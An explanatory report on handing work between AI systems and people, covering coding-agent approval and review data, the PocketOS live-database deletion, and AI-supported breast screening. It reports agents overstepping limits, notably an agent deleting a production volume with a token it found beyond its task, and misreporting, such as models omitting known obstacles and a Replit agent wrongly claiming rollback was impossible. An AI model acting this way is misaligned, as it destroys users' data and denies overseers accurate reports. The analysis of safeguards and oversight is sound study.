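| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step personally | 7% |
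| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

The left half of the table shows why the agent stopped to ask the user. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Most of the reasons in the table involve something only the user can provide, such as a preference or a password, and an agent can be good at asking for these yet still fail to notice that its code is wrong.

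Questions also delay an agent less if it can keep doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, as OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model does in Codex, the company's coding agent. If no answer comes, the model makes a sensible assumption where appropriate, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch easily. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. Among agents that customers had built on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks go wrong more often, this is the opposite of what the simple handover rule recommends. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when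 there are many steps.

Less intervention can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What the programmer has to know

When an agent gets stuck, the user has to understand the problem well enough to redirect the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to call it finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took about ten actions per instruction.

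Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task, then looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as a failed test, repeated attempts or an annoyed user. Novices still achieved at least part of what they wanted in 60% of these sessions, compared with about 80% for users with intermediate skill or better. Novices gave up without getting any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

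The relevant expertise was knowledge of the task, which a person could have without being a programmer. An accountant who has never used Python may know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, and notice when it breaks one. The measurement is somewhat circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a successful rescue could itself raise the user's rating. Still, the gap between novices and the rest is wide enough to suggest that a company can't count on just any employee to take over from a coding agent.

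### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this "auto mode", an automated check, instead of the user, decides whether each action can go ahead. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organizations on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

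Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues mainly that approval fatigue makes manual review unreliable. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, because Anthropic acknowledges that most of the actions were probably routine, and a careful person would approve those too. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no.

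The difference probably lies in what users have to judge. They can assess a plan by knowing what they want, but to assess a shell command they have to work out what it will do to the computer, perhaps for the fiftieth time that day. Many had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

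Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. In the most direct comparison, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

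Fatigue was only part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even when fresh, they missed more than four in five, so *q*, the person's chance of error in the handover rule, was already above 0.8. A company that halved the number of prompts would reduce fatigue but still have a poor safeguard.

The testers were working on unfamiliar code, and a wrong click had no consequences for them, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers protecting their own projects. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for real work, but real programmers would have to do more than six times better to match auto mode.

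Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's share would be lower even if it prevented no harmful actions.

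Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. An agent that doesn't wait for permission can run for hours, and customers who rely on it for longer jobs will presumably buy more of Anthropic's services. The company also chose which measures to publish. But Simon Willison, a software developer with no stake in the product, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, though he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

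The comparison tested auto mode only against a person who clicks through prompts. It didn't test how well people correct a plan, watch the agent work or review the finished code. The results are a good reason to stop asking people to approve every command, but they don't justify removing people from the other stages. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

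### More code than people can review

If people no longer approve each step, more depends on the review of the finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a business software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

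| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred for all developers at the same time, so AI may or may not have caused it. Gains at other companies would probably be smaller, because this company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the tools help most.

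The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. This is encouraging for error tolerance, since weaker review would normally let through more bad code and lead to more reverts. Automated reviews and tests may have caught errors that people no longer caught. He and colleagues cautiously interpret the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Programmers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that removing the change is the best remedy. If new checkout code rounds each discount down by a cent, customers may never complain, and then nobody will revert it. Programmers also don't revert code that works but is hard to understand, although it will slow down anyone who changes it later. When they do find a fault, they often repair it with a new change instead of removing the old one.

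He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. They couldn't see which files each fix touched, so they call this evidence suggestive. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. It isn't clear whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by AI.

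The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold while pull requests as a whole rose 1.8-fold. The reverted share fell, but the company had more bad changes to undo. If each one disrupts customers for ten minutes, they will notice more disruptions even though a smaller share of changes is reverted.

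The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and the typical pull request was longer. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This looks a lot like the fatigue that Anthropic found with permission prompts, although approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need none.

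Reviewers took AI-written code at least as seriously as other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final acceptance. The problem was the total volume, which the company handled mainly by sending more changes through automated review and, near the end, automatic approval.

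The decline extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without visible signs of AI received a formal review from another person, and this share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. The depth of review fell for both kinds. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. Some of that other code was probably AI-assisted code that the researchers couldn't detect, and longer code may need fewer comments per line. But a company that tracks only the share of changes reviewed could miss the decline in depth.

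He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Otherwise, how much review a change gets will depend on how busy the reviewers are. They might quickly approve a change to the payment system because it arrived late on a busy Friday, but spend an hour on the color of a button.

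### When the agent doesn't mention a problem

A reviewer with too much to read will naturally rely on the agent's own summary of its work, which may leave out what went wrong. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that two models it released in November were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They performed about as well as that model on most other tests of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the increase appeared in two tests involving obstacles such as a missing file, and that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

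Suppose the agent working on the shop's checkout can't find the file of sales tax rates. If it reports this, the programmer can supply the file in a minute. If it fills in plausible rates and reports that the checkout works, there is no handover, because nobody knows one is needed. The tests may also pass if the agent wrote them using the same invented rates. A reviewer would have to spot a few wrong numbers among hundreds of lines of otherwise good code.

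On Taobao, a worker could take over even when the AI agent didn't ask for help, because monitoring programs followed the chat and the customer could complain. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight may have only its report in the morning. She can rely less on that report by having someone else write the most important tests and preventing the agent from editing them. The coding tool can also attach a list of failed commands to each pull request, so the reviewer sees that the agent looked for the tax file and didn't find it, even if the agent's summary omits this.

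## Software: the deletion of PocketOS's live database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent ran a command that deleted PocketOS's live database. The command took effect at once, without going through tests or code review. PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It got its data back two days later from copies that its founder hadn't known he could rely on.

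### From a routine task to a missing database

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder posted on X on April 25, is the main source for what happened. Crane wrote that the deletion took place "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also dates it to April 24. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Crane's account, it took these steps:

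1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the passwords or keys that programs use to identify themselves.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
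4. To do so, it needed an API token, a digital key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he had no idea that it could also delete data.
5. The agent sent Railway a single command. The volume held live data, and Railway deleted it together with the backups stored there. This took nine seconds.

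Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. PocketOS restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had a PocketOS account, but the payment system was still billing them.

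On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Most of the two days therefore passed before the right person was working on the problem, and it isn't clear why. Crane's post includes a reply Cooper made on X soon after the deletion, but Crane also complains there that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

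### What Railway confirmed, and what the agent wrote

Railway's account appears in a blog post by its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

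Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. These narrower tokens restrict where someone can act but not what they can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains could presumably still have deleted the live site's data.

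They also differ on the backups. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the command made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore the data.

The agent's own explanation is the most widely quoted evidence, but also the weakest. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, hadn't checked, and had violated "every principle" it was given. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the process that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that AI agents can be sycophantic, and Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily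 on the agent's self-diagnosis.

A log of the agent's actions can be used to check some of what it wrote, such as whether it had opened Railway's documentation, but not its claim to have guessed. The agent also quoted two rules that didn't mention databases, a blunt order never to guess and a ban on destructive commands in git, a version control program, unless the user asks for them. The "confession" is therefore poor evidence that the agent understood a clear prohibition on deleting data and ignored it.

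### Why the safeguards failed

By default, Cursor asks the user to confirm commands, according to a staff reply in *Critical incident*, a 2026 thread on the company's forum about a different deletion. Users can switch this off with the Auto-Run setting, or list commands that never need approval. Crane's post doesn't mention which setting PocketOS used. If Auto-Run was on, probably nobody saw the command before it ran. If it was off, someone approved a web request that contained the word "volumeDelete" and a long identifier, with nothing to show that the volume held live data. People who click through dozens of permission prompts could easily miss the word.

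Railway didn't ask for approval either, since its API accepted the token alone. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident, explains that a destructive change through the dashboard did require an administrator, who also had to pass a second login check if the account had one.

A programmer would have had little chance of stopping the deletion, with only nine seconds to notice the command, work out which volume it referred to and stop the agent. Even then, the database might still have been deleted, because stopping Cursor doesn't cancel a command that Railway has already received.

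The backups failed because they were on the same volume as the database, so the same command deleted both. A backup on the same volume helps if a programmer overwrites a table by mistake, but not if the whole volume is lost. PocketOS's older backup survived, and without it the rental companies would have had even less to work with on Saturday. But it could not restore anything added in the three months since it was made, which is a very long gap for a booking system.

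### Who was at fault

Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and considered Railway's failures arguably worse. Information Age reports that some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, to which he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." O'Reilly, the technology publisher, ran an article arguing that AI amplifies existing problems instead of causing them.

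The model made a bad mistake. A careful programmer who hit a credential problem in a test environment would have asked a colleague before deleting a disk. But PocketOS was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model, and such accidents have continued with later models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These cases show that a company can't treat a better model as a replacement for backups, though they don't show how often agents do this, and newer models may well do it less often per task.

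Cursor had advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from altering or destroying live systems, but they didn't stop this one. In the forum reply, Cursor's staff also acknowledge that its protection for files outside a project doesn't apply to terminal commands. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker still, because nothing enforces it if the model doesn't follow it.

An accident eleven days earlier provides the best evidence about Railway's part. On April 13, a customer trying to fix a database with two volumes attached deleted the wrong one with the same API command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer's forum post, describes this as the customer's own mistake and doesn't mention AI. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So Railway had already seen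 this command destroy live data by accident, and it had a remedy, the 48-hour window, that it hadn't applied to the API.

That reply also didn't mention disaster backups. Railway may have had no usable copy of that volume, or the employee may not have known to look for one. PocketOS got its data back after its founder reached Railway's chief executive with a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. Most customers can't count on reaching a chief executive that way.

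PocketOS was partly to blame because it had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Leaving the token there is easier to excuse, because Railway's setup process hid how powerful it was. The lack of an outside copy mattered more, and the documentation had included a warning about it. The agent caused the accident, but on balance Railway's design accounts for most of the harm. If Railway had applied the dashboard's delay to the agent's deletion, Crane could have cancelled it on Friday afternoon.

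### Delayed deletion and its limits

After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and began delaying the deletion of backups too. According to Abdelwahab's earlier post, the system marks a volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators. It restores the volume if someone cancels the deletion and otherwise deletes the data permanently. If the process fails, the system removes the mark, so the data stays in place.

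Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This is reasonable for rare and drastic actions, but companies also use the API for scripts that run unattended, and these would stall at every confirmation. A delay lets the script continue and still gives a person two days to object.

A two-day delay may be too short, because the window to stop a deletion requested on Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, before many offices have read the warning email. A delay also doesn't help if the agent can skip it, for example because its token allows immediate deletion.

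It also doesn't cover every way of losing data. Some time after the PocketOS incident, a command run inside another Railway customer's database erased its contents, including a business's bookings and financial records. In the resulting thread, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a reply explained that the volume was intact, so the safeguards that had helped PocketOS didn't apply. Only the customer's own backups could have restored the data. The customer complained, with some justification, that Railway's blog post had implied broader protection.

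A second way to make an action reversible is to hold it back until someone has reviewed it. Railway's dashboard can collect changes into a batch that has no effect until the user applies it. In May, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reported that the dashboard's built-in AI assistant had deleted a customer's database volume. The customer's screenshots showed that the deletion was only a proposal, which someone had then discarded. The safeguard may not always have worked, though. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, had reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the assistant did delete a disk, and the thread contains no answer from Railway.

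An agent can also test its changes on a copy of the live system. In Latent Space's *Railway*, a podcast interview from May, Cooper proposes giving the agent such a copy, with personal data masked, and requiring it to ask a person before applying its changes. Without such safeguards, he says, an agent working on live systems will eventually destroy the database. Cooper sells the kind of service he recommends, but his customers' experience supports him. The copy has to be fully separate, however, because PocketOS had a staging environment and the agent could still reach the live data from it.

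### Replit and Amazon

PocketOS's accident resembles one from July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the tool. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. After the deletion, it told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up on a fallback that worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between test and live databases.

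In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of AI's role, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

Whatever caused Amazon's outages, a senior engineer may well spot a risky change that a junior one would miss. But requiring senior review wouldn't help in a case like PocketOS's, where the agent never submitted a change for review. It also takes up the time of the engineers who are hardest to replace.

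### Sorting actions by what they can destroy

Car rental software sounds like a low-stakes use of AI, and most of the agent's work fit that description. It could have written bad code in the staging environment all afternoon and done almost no harm. But deleting the volume was high-stakes, even though it was part of the same task. As the simple handover rule implies, error tolerance therefore depends on the action rather than on the industry or even the assignment.

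To assess its risk, a company should look at what an agent's credentials allow as well as what the agent has been asked to do. PocketOS's agent had a harmless assignment, but its token allowed it to delete the live database. A daily backup in a separate account that the token couldn't access would have limited the loss to about a day of bookings. If the token could only change domains, the agent would have received an error message instead of deleting the database, and it might then have asked for help. It might also have looked for another token, so the company would still need the backup.

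## Medicine: sharing breast screening between AI and radiologists

PocketOS's founder knew within minutes that his data was gone, but when a radiologist overlooks a tumor on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), the clinic tells the woman that all is well, and the mistake may go unnoticed until she finds a lump a year later. Breast screening programs therefore need people in place before anyone knows whether something has gone wrong.

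In Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a radiologist read every mammogram, and an AI system chose which ones a second radiologist should also read. The clinics found more cancers this way, with 44% fewer readings. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for a system that leaves out the radiologist when it classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, an approach the Swedish trial didn't test.

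### Why two people read each mammogram

Screening finds cancer in roughly one woman in 200. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) bases its estimates on a radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour. At that pace, a radiologist comes across a cancer about once every four hours, so it's easy to miss one.

Most organized programs in Europe therefore use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a consensus or arbitration process usually follows to determine whether to recall the woman for further tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a 2026 paper on Norway's program.

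In double reading, a second radiologist serves as a human fallback for the first. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about 2,300 extra readings. Many countries struggle to find enough radiologists for double reading. The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) projects that the shortfall will reach 40% by 2028.

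Programs differ in how independent the two readings are. In Germany the radiologists work separately. In the region around Malmö, where MASAI took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's conclusion, which may make it easier to repeat a mistake.

### How MASAI divided the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Half got ordinary double reading without AI. For the other half, a system called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what followed:

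- **Scores 1 to 7:** one radiologist read the mammogram.
- **Scores 8 and 9:** one radiologist read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas.
- **Score 10:** two radiologists read it, also with marks. The system flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologists saw the score from the start but looked at the image before switching on the marks, which gave them a chance to form their own view. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. In the 342 cases where the software failed to process a mammogram, radiologists used standard reading instead.

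A radiologist therefore made every decision to recall or clear a woman. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and only 7.2% scored high enough for two. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram with a tumor, only one radiologist read it, without the AI's marks, but that radiologist could still spot the tumor. Because so much depended on that one reader, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone in the trial.

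Researchers usually try to prevent AI output from swaying the human reader, because of automation bias. MASAI's designers wanted some of this influence, hoping that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to recall healthy women and that a high score would make them look more closely. Many other studies replace one of the two radiologists with AI and have a person settle disagreements. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, found this to be the most common design.

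### Results for 1,000 women

The table converts the trial's totals into what a clinic could expect for every 1,000 women it screens. The figures for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, come from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). The other figures come from Hernström and colleagues.

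| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Recalled women who had no cancer | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Readings by radiologists | 2,075 | 1,155 |

With AI, the clinic finds 1.4 more cancers and recalls almost the same number of healthy women. The clinic also needs 920 fewer readings, which saves about 18 hours of a radiologist's time at 50 readings an hour. Double reading takes slightly more than 2,000 readings because the total includes readings at consensus meetings.

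The increase in cancers found, from 262 to 338 across the trial, is too large to attribute to chance. It may be larger or smaller in other countries, because the trial used one brand of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, in a program that recalls few women by international standards.

An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues shows where the radiologists' effort went for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 306 of whom received no score.

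| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

At the top of the scale, radiologists were useful mainly for dismissing false alarms. They recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and half of the women they recalled had cancer. An AI that recalled everyone with that score would have called in almost 2,500 more women. The radiologists were also willing to overrule the AI when it flagged a woman as extra-high risk. Over the whole trial they recalled just 39% of these women, despite being instructed to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

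The table lists only six cancers at the bottom of the scale, all found by radiologists who had seen the AI's low score. It omits any that both the AI and the radiologist missed, and the researchers had to wait two years to count those.

### What interval cancers show

A clinic can't count its missed cancers on the day of screening, because it doesn't biopsy women it has cleared. It could also find more cancers and still miss just as many dangerous ones, if the extra ones were harmless. Researchers therefore follow the women and count interval cancers. The MASAI team defined these as cancers that screening had failed to detect and that were diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

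Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% and none in the other 69%, either because the tumor had grown since or because the image didn't reveal it. In a randomized trial, both groups should have about the same number of these invisible tumors, so a clear difference in interval cancers would have to come from the reading.

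MASAI didn't find a clear difference in interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with these cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. A gap of 11 women could easily be due to chance, although Science Media Centre Spain wrote in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that AI-assisted screening "achieved a 12% reduction".

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking the savings in reading time into account. At the trial's rates, that would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. The AI procedure passed because the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, stayed below the 20% margin.

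This is good evidence that halving the reading didn't cause a large increase in interval cancers, but weaker evidence about avoidable misses. If the Swiss share also applied in Sweden, only about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women would have been visible at screening. An 18% rise in the total would add 0.32, and if all of these were visible tumors, avoidable misses would rise by more than half. That is unlikely, given how many more cancers the AI group's radiologists found, but the interval cancer figures alone don't rule it out.

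Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. About two-thirds of this improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen by many more than 11.

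Most of the extra cancers found with AI would probably have stayed unnoticed until the next screening, or would never have harmed the woman. Finding a tumor one round earlier can spare her harsher treatment. Overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have harmed her, leads to treatment she didn't need, and nobody can tell afterward that it was unnecessary. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most of the extra ones were small invasive tumors, and low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that haven't spread into surrounding tissue), which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. The next screening rounds should give a better answer, because if AI finds harmful cancers earlier, the AI group should then have fewer advanced ones.

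### False alarms and missed cancers

The two errors in the trial lead to very different kinds of human fallback. If a radiologist wrongly suspects cancer, the clinic calls the woman back, takes more images and may do a biopsy. Lång and colleagues allowed six weeks for the reading and first investigations after the last woman joined, so clinics probably discover most false alarms within weeks. False alarms still do harm, because the woman may spend those weeks afraid that she has cancer, and a biopsy is unpleasant and costs money. But a recall automatically brings in people who look more carefully, and they usually correct the error.

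A missed cancer has no such next step. The woman gets an all-clear, and her next mammogram is 18 months to two years away in Sweden and three years away in the UK. Unlike the shop's customer with the wrong refund, she can't see the error herself, so until then the fallback depends on her noticing a symptom and going to a doctor. By the time a lump appears, the tumor may have spread.

This is why screening programs accept nearly three false alarms for every cancer they find. It is also why a single accuracy figure would be misleading. A system that called every mammogram normal would be right for more than 99% of women but would miss every cancer.

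In the simple handover rule, the cost of an uncaught error, *C*, is therefore much higher for a wrong all-clear than for a wrong recall. If an AI is allowed to act on its own, it has to be right almost every time when it clears women, but it can be fairly unreliable when it sends them for more tests, as long as the clinic has enough staff to do the tests.

### Mammograms that no radiologist sees

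In October 2025, Vara received a certificate for AI that acts as an independent second reader. Vara's newer certificate covers what AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* calls autonomous triage. The AI can report a clearly normal mammogram by itself, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. Vara says this is the world's first certified product of its kind. A monitoring program sets the threshold for each clinic and tracks changes in the mammography machines and in daily performance. Vara told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that this program helped it meet the European Union's requirement for human oversight.

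MASAI's results provide a reasonable case for having no radiologist read mammograms with AI scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists had to read about 5,000 of them to find one cancer, more than twice the 2,300 extra readings that double reading takes to find one. If nobody had read them, the clinics would have avoided two-thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group and missed six of its 244 cancers, or 2.5%. A Norwegian study points to a similar trade-off. Yao and Chae's *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), a commentary on that study, estimates that human reading would fall by about 70% and that 2.7% of the cancers found by screening would be missed.

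Fewer readings would also mean fewer false alarms. Radiologists in MASAI recalled 440 women with scores of 1 to 9, and 404 of them did not have cancer. Some of these women would have been spared the worry if no radiologist had read their mammograms, though the published figures don't separate scores of 1 to 7 from the rest.

Clinics could also use the time they save to read suspicious mammograms more closely. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared screening with and without AI on the same 31,301 women. Under the AI approach, nobody read the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), this cut the number of readings by 63.6% and raised the cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Recalls rose from 48 to 55 per 1,000, so for each extra cancer found, about six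 more women without cancer were recalled.

ScreenPoint makes Transpara, the AI system used in the trial, so it has an interest in the result, though it states that Transpara isn't certified for this use. It reports that the AI approach missed 11 cancers and the approach without AI missed 54. In ten of those 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, which suggests that these cancers were hard to see. The gap of 43 doesn't match the detection rates, which imply that the AI approach found about 30 more cancers. The comparison can't include cancers that both approaches missed, since those would surface only later.

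The evidence for Vara's own product is less direct. The Next Web article *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode. MASAI's interval cancer results don't show whether AI can safely clear mammograms alone either, because a radiologist also read the low-risk ones.

The most serious objection is that a clinic without that radiologist would struggle to notice if its AI got worse. Suppose a program has AI clear 100,000 mammograms a year and asks a radiologist to check a random 5% of them. At MASAI's rate, she would find one cancer in those 5,000. If the AI started to miss twice as many, she would find about two, and nobody could tell this from bad luck. The program would have to wait for interval cancers to appear, and by then the AI would have cleared tens of thousands more women.

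Such failures could also be correlated, because a new mammography machine or a software update can shift the scores for a whole clinic. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 Norwegian study, found that a newer version of an AI system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A threshold chosen for one version may therefore not suit the next, even when the newer version is better. Vara's monitoring program could probably catch a sudden shift in the scores, but it would have more trouble with a rare type of tumor that the AI has always scored too low, because there would be no shift to detect.

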